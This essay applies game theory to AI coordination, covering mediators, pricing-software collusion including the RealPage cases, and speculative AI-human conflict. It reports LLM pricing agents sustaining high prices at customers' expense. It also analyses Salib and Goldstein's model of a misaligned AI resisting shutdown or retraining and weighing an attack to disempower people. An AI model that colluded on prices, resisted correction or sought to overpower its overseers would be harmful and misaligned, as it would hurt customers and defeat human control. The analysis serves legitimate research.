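Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI agents need mediators, such as platforms that restrict their options, pay them or send them signals. In one example, two companies choose how their negotiating agents will communicate. If both choose free-form language, the first company gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose structured messages, the payoffs are reversed, and if their choices differ, each loses 2. A mediator can toss a coin to pick a format and recommend it to both. Each company then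 gets 4 on average, and neither gains by ignoring the recommendation.

A mediator can also determine which option both companies choose by promising a payment it never has to make. It could promise the first company an extra 6 whenever that company chooses language and the second chooses structured messages. Language is then the first company's best choice whatever the second does, so the second chooses language too, and the mediator owes nothing. The equivalent promise to the second company would make both choose structured messages. The companies coordinate perfectly in either case, but which one receives the promise determines who gets 5 and who gets 3.

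Changing the available options can also leave someone worse off. In another of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, banning a tool raises the two sides' total payoff from 7.80 to 8.47 but lowers the payoff of the side that would have used it from 3.90 to 3.85. They acknowledge that mediation could also harm outsiders, such as the tool's supplier, and suggest counting those outsiders as players or requiring that nobody lose.

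Ordinary people can design fair recommendations when the incentives allow it. Anufriev and colleagues asked people to write recommendations for robots that would follow them only if doing so was in the robots' interest. Participants earned more when the worse-off robot did better. In the battle of the sexes, 79% found the best solution, a coin toss between the two equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, only 37% accepted that they had to recommend defection, and many kept recommending cooperation even though the robots would never cooperate. A developer could make the same mistake by publishing an admirable rule that its users have an incentive to ignore.

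Those designers had a reason to care about the worse-off player. A developer may instead earn more from one group of users, or from a format it owns. When users prefer different equilibria, it could limit its influence by tossing a coin in public or by alternating between those equilibria.

A developer could also let users choose the rule. McAdams and Nadler describe an experiment by Tyran and Feld in which groups of three played a public goods game with a penalty for not contributing that was too small to make contributing profitable. People contributed three times as much when their group had voted for the penalty as when the experimenters imposed it. The vote may have worked because players learned from it that most of their group intended to contribute, which they could not learn from an imposed rule.

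## Pricing software as a case from deployed systems

Many competing sellers already let software recommend or set their prices, so pricing is one of the few areas where researchers can look outside the laboratory for evidence that a developer influences which equilibrium its users reach. The players here are the sellers, and their customers are outsiders who pay more when the sellers coordinate well.

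### One market, many stable prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used a simple market with two sellers. Their products are similar and cost 1 each to supply. The cheaper seller gets more of the customers, but not all of them. The paper's demand formula gives these profits per round:

| Prices | Seller A's profit | Seller B's profit |
|---|---|---|
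| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| A charges 1.66, B charges 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

If the sellers set prices only once, both charge 1.47 in equilibrium. Their combined profit is highest when both charge 1.92, but each could then earn more by undercutting the other.

Repetition changes this, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each seller will go back to 1.47 for good if the other cuts its price. A seller that undercuts then gains about 7.5 once and loses about 11.4 in every later round. Charging 1.92 is therefore an equilibrium if the chance of another round is at least about 40%. The same threat can sustain any price between 1.47 and 1.92, so customers may pay very different prices in the same market.

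When sellers move from the lowest of these prices to the highest, the two together earn about 23 more per round. The value their customers get from the products, minus what they pay, falls by about 39.

### Programs that keep prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated sellers that set prices by Q-learning, which learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward in the long run. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating. If one cut its price, the others punished it with lower prices for a while, then gradually returned to high prices. The result held with different numbers of sellers and with unequal costs.

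These programs need long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit them, so it was unclear whether real firms would use them. Language models don't need that training. In an experiment by Fish and colleagues, two GPT-4 agents, each acting for a different seller, set prices for 300 rounds. The agents saw past prices and their own sales and profits. They couldn't message each other, and their prompts didn't identify the competitor as a program.

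Both versions of the prompt told the agent to maximise long-run profit. The first also told it not to take actions that "undermine profitability", while the second added that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Neither mentioned collusion. Over 21 runs each, both prompts led to prices above the one-round equilibrium, but the first led to much higher prices, with profits close to a monopolist's. When asked, agents given the first prompt also answered that undercutting sells more. The wording therefore seems to have changed which considerations influenced their pricing, rather than supplying information they lacked.

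Warnings about price wars in the agents' written plans were one reason for the high prices. Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with such a warning, which raised its next price by about 0.04 on average. Substituting plans to undercut the competitor lowered the next price by about the same amount. These shifts are small in a market where a monopolist would charge 0.92 above cost, so warnings in any one round explain only part of the result.

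It is less clear that the high prices were an equilibrium. Agents lowered their prices after a competitor's cut, but only slightly on average. With the first prompt, a cut from 1.92 to 1.66 would lead the other agent to lower its next price by about 0.03, and a lasting cut would eventually lower it by about 0.05. The undercutter would then earn about 39 per round instead of 33.7. A large cut might provoke a stronger response than this average suggests. If it would not, prices stayed high because the agents tended not to undercut each other, and a competitor could have earned more by doing so.

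Fish and colleagues found similar results with GPT-5.2, so the collusion isn't limited to older models. A shopkeeper could cause it without meaning to. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered no.

### German petrol stations

Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret because firms rarely reveal how they set prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations used it, so they looked for sudden, lasting changes in signs of automated pricing. For example, a station that began changing its prices much more often had probably adopted the software. Most of the changes they found happened around 2017.

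Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't. A station might adopt it because local demand is growing, which would raise its margin anyway. To reduce this problem, the researchers used adoption decisions by the brands' headquarters, which should depend less on conditions at any one station.

Margins rose after fuel stations adopted pricing software, but Assad and colleagues found no increase at stations without local competitors. If the software had simply been better at judging what drivers would pay, those stations should have gained too. In areas with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software. When both did, margins rose by 28%, according to a 2020 version of the study. That increase would take a margin of 8 cents a litre to about 10 cents.

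This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. It fits the simulations, in which prices stay high only if both sellers keep them high. However, the researchers used the prices themselves to infer which sellers had adopted the software, and margins alone are not enough to tell whether the programs learned to punish price cuts or avoided competition in some other way.

Stations might also have bought their software from the same supplier. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) discusses the risk that a supplier could act as a hub for collusion among the firms that use its product. US prosecutors alleged this kind of collusion over apartment rents.

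### What prosecutors alleged about RealPage

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six landlords to the case in January 2025. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), written for a settlement with one of those landlords, Willow Bridge, sets out the main allegations.

According to the complaint, competing landlords sent RealPage confidential data every day, including how many leases tenants had renewed, on what terms and at what price. RealPage then used each landlord's data to recommend rents to rival landlords. The department alleged that landlords unlawfully agreed to share this information and that, by using the software as RealPage had designed it, they also unlawfully agreed to align their prices. The Federal Register (2025) records a further claim that RealPage monopolised,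 or tried to monopolise, the market for this kind of software.

The states also allege that RealPage pushed property managers to accept its recommendations automatically, according to *Court Sides with Attorney General Rayfield, Allows RealPage Rent-Pricing Case to Move* (Nguyen, 2026), written for Oregon's Department of Justice.

If the allegations are true, the design combined several ways of selecting an equilibrium. A landlord who raises rents alone risks empty apartments. That risk is smaller if competitors get recommendations from the same model, and smaller still if most of them accept those recommendations by default.

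RealPage has denied wrongdoing and said landlords are free to reject its recommendations. That freedom matters legally, but it doesn't rule out coordination. Players in Duffy and Feltovich's experiment were also free to ignore recommendations, but they usually followed the best ones.

### A settlement about design

The department and RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025, and a federal judge approved the deal in May 2026, as Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) states that there was no trial, no ruling on the facts and no admission by RealPage. Its terms read much like a product specification:

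| Feature | New rule |
|---|---|
| Data used to recommend a rent | No confidential data from other owners' properties, with a narrow exception for properties that lack two years of their own data |
| Data used to train the models | Other owners' confidential data must be at least 12 months old and not from current leases |
| Automatic acceptance | Allowed only within limits that each user sets |
| Caps on changes to the recommended rent | The same percentage for rises and falls |
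| Rejected recommendations | RealPage may not discourage rejections or reward acceptance |

The rule on caps shows how a small setting could affect rents. Suppose software could raise a $2,000 rent by up to 5% a day but lower it by only 1%. One day of unusually high demand could add $100, and the software would need five days to undo the increase.

Another term restricts a focal point that contains no confidential information. RealPage sometimes uses a "synthetic curve", an artificial estimate of supply or demand created without any landlord's records. Under the term, it can no longer use the same curve for different owners in the same metropolitan area. Competitors who rely on the same curve could set similar rents without learning anything about each other.

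A court-appointed monitor will check compliance for three years and can inspect the code. One critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* said the deal "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing". The deal does let competing landlords keep using the same company's models, so their rents could still move together to some extent.

### Where the cases stand

The federal settlement did not end the states' lawsuit. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026) reported on October 2 that a court had refused to dismiss it. In New Jersey's separate case, a judge dismissed some claims but let others proceed. Koenig's *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims* (2026) reports that the others survived because New Jersey alleges that all but one of the landlords largely handed their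 pricing decisions to RealPage. At this stage judges ask whether the alleged conduct would break the law if it occurred, so neither ruling is a finding that RealPage or the landlords colluded.

Renters also brought a class action. Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million. According to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the defendants who settled deny all wrongdoing and the court has not decided who is right.

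RealPage won a preliminary injunction in its challenge to a New York law against rent-fixing software, and the state has asked the court to reconsider the injunction, according to Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*.

The settlement amounts don't measure how much the software raised rents, because both sides also settled to avoid the risk and cost of a trial. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim estimated the increase at about $25 a month per apartment, while the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in December 2024 that it averaged about $70 for apartments whose landlords used pricing algorithms. Both figures depend on a model of what landlords would have charged if they had competed, and nobody can observe those rents. Software can also raise rents by detecting high demand sooner, and that effect is difficult to separate from coordination.

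### When a focal point counts as collusion

The meeting sign in Schelling's department store helps people find each other and harms nobody. A recommended rent can also help landlords coordinate, but tenants bear the cost. A developer therefore can't judge a focal point only by whether its users like the result.

US law on price-fixing requires an agreement. Sellers who watch each other's prices and independently keep their own high usually don't break it. This makes it difficult to prosecute sellers who use programs like those of Calvano and colleagues, since nobody may have agreed to anything or even know what the programs have learned. Prosecutors have more evidence to use when sellers share software, because people chose to license it, supply it with data and follow its advice.

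Courts have disagreed about how far this argument goes. In December 2024, a judge let a case proceed against Yardi, another maker of property software. According to Bloomberg Law's *Yardi Systems Loses Bid to Toss Algorithm Price-Fixing Suit* (2024), he accepted that renters had plausibly alleged a "per se" violation, meaning conduct so clearly anticompetitive that the renters would not have to prove it harmed competition. Two other rulings in similar cases had reached the opposite conclusion.

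A developer that offers competing businesses a common price, or a default that leads them to one, takes a legal risk even if it threatens nobody and lets users opt out. Saying that the model chose the price may not help. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance" (quoted by Fish and colleagues).

Pricing software is weaker evidence about how people and conversational AI would coordinate. Landlords and petrol stations all gain when prices rise, so they had a reason to follow the software even if they didn't trust it more broadly. The tenants and drivers who paid those prices never dealt with the software directly. Even in the experiments with language models, the agents set prices against each other, and no person had to decide whether to rely on an agent.

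## Untested arguments about more capable AI

A court can order RealPage to change its software because people own the company and answer for what it sells. But future AI systems might pursue goals of their own, find gaps in rules faster than people can close them, or make binding promises to each other. Claims about which equilibria people would reach with such systems rest mostly on reasoning, because experiments so far have used weaker systems and small stakes.

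### Training for a world that reacts

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, object to how developers train AI. A model learns from a fixed body of text and then from a fixed measure of reward, and its developer tests it on fixed benchmarks. But once released, it deals with people, firms and other AI systems that change their behaviour in response to it.

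In one example, three AI booking services learn to reserve restaurant tables they may not need, so that their users always have one. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and pricing programs react to the apparent demand. On a Friday night, fully booked restaurants have empty tables while hundreds of people can't get in, even though each system did what its developer asked.

Trivedi and colleagues therefore define cooperation as the process by which a society selects good equilibria and avoids bad ones, a process that may involve competition. They measure the harm a new system could do as the welfare of the old equilibrium minus that of the new one. If an AI's arrival moved Skyrms's hunters from Stag to Hare, their total payoff would fall from 8 to 6, so the harm would be 2.

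They also argue that training of this kind can undermine itself. A booking strategy might win an agent's users ten more tables a night if restaurants changed nothing. If restaurants respond in a way that takes fifteen tables away from those users, the strategy appears to gain ten tables in training but actually loses five. Trivedi and colleagues show that this happens when others respond strongly enough and their responses hurt the system that provoked them. Responses can also help, as in a stag hunt, where an agent that sticks to joint plans gives its users a reason to do the same. The argument is strongest where systems compete for something scarce, such as tables or attention.

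Trivedi and colleagues respond to the objection that a sufficiently capable system might predict how everyone will react. They argue that a prediction changes the behaviour it describes, and that two systems modelling each other must end the recursion at some point. Even a correct prediction would not give the system the right to decide questions on which people expect a say.

The evidence on prediction is mixed. Trivedi and colleagues cite GPT-4's failure to coordinate in Akata and colleagues' repeated games, but GPT-4 did take turns when prompted to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. Chirra and colleagues' programs also worked well with unfamiliar partners. Neither experiment covers a population that adapts to a popular product over months or years.

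Some of those slow changes affect people's skills. Radiologists who always work with AI may get worse at reading scans alone. In the stag hunt, this would be like a hunter getting worse at catching hares. If her expected payoff from hunting hares falls from 3 to 1, hunting Stag becomes worthwhile when she is 25% sure of her partner, rather than 75%, so she relies on her partner more even though the partner is no more reliable.

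The proposed remedy is to design institutions along with the models. For example, the designers of a marketplace for AI agents could revise its rules on bidding and reputation as the agents adapt. Trivedi and colleagues argue that existing laws and regulators are not enough, because a capable system can treat their rules as something to get around. They compare this to car safety, which needed seatbelts and crumple zones as well as lawsuits after accidents.

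Trivedi and colleagues recommend evaluating systems before release against other players who adapt to them. These players could be simulated populations, people who return for several sessions, or attackers who learn from each attempt. The evaluators would have to say which kind of equilibrium they are looking for and make scores comparable between systems. Trivedi and colleagues know of no existing evaluation that does all of this.

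Testing the broader claim by Trivedi and colleagues would require a different comparison. Researchers could train two equally skilled agents, one with fixed partners and one with partners that adapt, and have groups of people work with each for several weeks. If Trivedi and colleagues are right, the agent trained with fixed partners should start well but then fall behind the other, and its groups should settle on poor equilibria more often. The gap should also widen as models become more capable. If it narrowed instead, that would be strong evidence against their claim.

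### Rights that make peace pay

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein consider open conflict between people and an AI. The AI in Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, has goals that differ from its owner's. It has some chance of escaping human control, but a fight would be risky for both sides. Its owner wants to shut it down or retrain it, and it has reason to prevent that. Each side can attack, meaning try to disempower the other permanently, or leave the other alone:

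| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which attacking corresponds to defecting. The numbers are illustrative, based on the assumptions that an attacker can seize resources, that fighting destroys some of them, and that attacking is better than having to defend.

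Several obvious legal solutions fail. Threatening to punish the AI adds little, because it already expects to be shut down. People could promise not to shut it down, but they would be tempted to break that promise if they expected the AI to grow stronger. A contract to keep the peace has a similar weakness, because the side that broke it might leave no court to enforce it and nobody able to sue.

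Courts can, however, enforce ordinary contracts. For example, an AI might agree to invent a vaccine in return for computing power. In Salib and Goldstein's model of a sale, buyer and seller get 3 each if both perform and 1 each if neither does. Without a contract, if only one side performs, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. With a contract, the side that cheats has to compensate the other, and each gets 2 after legal costs. Each side then gets more by performing, whatever the other does.

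Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. Each sale is small, but together they could make peace worth far more than anything either side could seize by force.

To see how this changes the conflict, suppose peace also gives each side future trade worth some amount T. Mutual peace then pays 3,000 + T. Once T is above 2,000, attacking a peaceful opponent no longer pays, and the dilemma becomes a stag hunt:

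| Value of future trade to each side | How sure a side must be that the other will keep the peace |
|---|---|
| 0 | Attacking always pays more |
| 2,500 | 67% |
| 3,000 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 25% |
| 11,000 | 10% |

Salib and Goldstein write that cooperation could become the dominant strategy, meaning the better choice whatever the other side does. In this example it never does, because a peaceful side that is attacked still gets nothing. Mutual attack therefore remains an equilibrium however valuable trade becomes. Trade makes peace possible and then easier to reach, but each side still needs a reason to expect it. Salib and Goldstein suggest that law could help here too, as a focal point. That would extend McAdams's theory of law to a player that may not share people's sense of what is obvious.

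### When trade is not enough

The argument depends on the AI having something to gain from people. In an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. A co-author replied that a key question is whether people keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing something.

People have a comparative advantage in producing something if they give up less to produce it than an AI does, even if the AI is better at everything. Suppose an AI can write 100 programs or do 10 repairs in an hour, while a person can write one program or do one repair. The AI gives up ten programs for each repair it does, while the person gives up only one. If the AI trades the person five programs for each repair, both gain.

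But the AI might gain more by taking the land and energy that people use. In the original payoffs, an attack on a peaceful opponent destroys 1,000 of the 6,000 available. An AI that could take everything without damage would gain 3,000 rather than 2,000 by attacking, so trade would have to be worth more than 3,000 to deter it. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to moderately powerful AI, though they think that range could be wide. They doubt that law can do much about a system that could reliably overpower humanity.

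Rights could also help an AI leave that range, because it could spend its earnings on more computing power until it no longer needed to trade. People who foresaw this would have a reason to attack early, much as players in a repeated game have a reason to defect early if they know which round is last. Salib and Goldstein hold that trade avoids this problem because it makes both sides richer. But trade avoids it only if people expect that trading with them will still be worthwhile for the AI after it becomes stronger.

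### Bargaining without looking

More capable systems might be able to make promises that no court needs to enforce. In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems that bargain by each submitting a program. The programs can read each other and make binding conditional demands. It seems such agents should always be able to reach a deal.

Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 10 units and get nothing if their demands add up to more than 10. Bob could read Alice's program before submitting his own and then ask for whatever it leaves him. But Alice can anticipate this and have her program demand 7 if Bob looked first, since someone who looks is probably willing to adjust. Looking therefore gets Bob 3. If he doesn't look and demands 5, he gets 5 when Alice's program demands 5 or less and nothing when it still demands 7. He does better by not looking if he is more than 60% sure that her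 program will demand 5 or less.

Bob could instead submit a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands clash, but Alice's program can check for this and demand more. DiGiovanni argues that Alice and Bob also may not be able to rely on thinking alike to settle on the same fair demand, because two agents can share a theory of rational choice and still describe the problem differently or notice different evidence.

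Now suppose Bob is 70% sure Alice will demand 5, so he demands 5 without looking. Alice thinks Bob is 80% likely to settle for 3 and 20% likely to demand 5. She demands 7 because she expects that to earn her 5.6 on average, while demanding 5 would earn her 5. Their demands add up to 12, so both get nothing. Both chose sensibly given their beliefs, but this is not a Nash equilibrium, because either would have chosen differently had they known the other's demand.

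DiGiovanni argues that theorists should ask what advanced agents would believe about each other, rather than assume that they will reach an equilibrium, but does not claim that such failures are inevitable. Capable agents could learn each other's habits from past behaviour, though DiGiovanni argues that their earlier dealings may have had lower stakes and that their beliefs may have changed since. Agents can also predict others by asking what they would do themselves, but this works only with agents that reason in much the same way.

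The problem between Alice and Bob arises because they want different outcomes. In Skyrms's stag hunt, Alice would have no reason to penalise Bob for looking at her program, because she gains if he sees that it hunts Stag. Openness is therefore safer for an agent that shares a project with its user than for one that negotiates a price.

DiGiovanni also suggests that the predecessors of AI bargainers, such as their developers, might have an incentive to coordinate even if the AI systems do not. One possible reason is that developers can make a deal before anyone knows whose system will be in the stronger position.

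They could look for a safe Pareto improvement, which is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as the original bargaining would have, whatever its outcome. This is hard because making failure less harmful could encourage agents to demand more. DiGiovanni describes programs that offer to renegotiate a failed bargain only if the other side would have made the same demands without that offer, so an agent that demands more because of the offer loses it.

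### Norms for complete strangers

A more speculative proposal applies Schelling's meeting question to morality. Members of very different civilisations are asked whether stealing is good or bad, and each tries to give the most common answer. A simple argument supports "bad": a group whose members must constantly guard their belongings has less time and energy for anything else, whether the group is a company, a country or a planet. The case for "good" takes much more explaining. If everyone expects the others to notice this, "bad" becomes the focal point. An AI and a person with different goals might find common rules in the same way, though either could recognise a rule without obeying it.

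But the question may not be an obvious one to ask outside human circumstances. If one central intelligence ran a civilisation, taking resources from another member might be routine, much as a programmer stops one coding agent and gives its computing time to another. Other civilisations might treat stealing from members and stealing from outsiders as separate questions with opposite answers. A defender can reply that groups also belong to larger groups, which suffer when their members raid each other. That reply is weaker where nobody can police the larger group, or where one side is too strong to need the other's goodwill.

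Today's language models learned from human writing, yet they already differ from people in what they find salient. Agents that share no history with people would probably differ at least as much.

### Where the arguments part

Salib and Goldstein see enforceable promises as a way out of conflict, while DiGiovanni describes bargainers who can make such promises and still fail to agree. Both could be right. In Salib and Goldstein's example of a sale, the buyer values the goods at 6 and the seller at 1. Any price from 1 to 5 leaves both at least as well off as no sale. A court can enforce an agreed price, but it can't make the two sides agree. People and AI systems could therefore have reliable contracts and still lose valuable trades because each side committed to demanding too much.

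The arguments also differ in how much they require the players to have in common. Using law as a focal point requires people and AI to see the same rule as the obvious one. The proposal about stealing rests on the hope that all civilisations would see the same rule as obvious, whereas DiGiovanni expects agents to predict each other accurately only if they reason alike. Researchers could start testing this now by asking people, and models from several developers, which rule the other side would follow in a dispute, and rewarding matching answers. They could also let models write bargaining programs and see how often a model chooses not to look at its opponent's program.

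The balance of power is much harder to study. Trade deters an AI from fighting only while the AI would lose more by fighting than it could gain. Trivedi and colleagues' appeal to legitimacy has a similar limit, because people can withdraw from an arrangement they reject only if the AI still needs them or cannot force them to stay. Researchers can give one player in a laboratory game the power to take everything, but they can't learn from the game what an AI would do if it really had that power.
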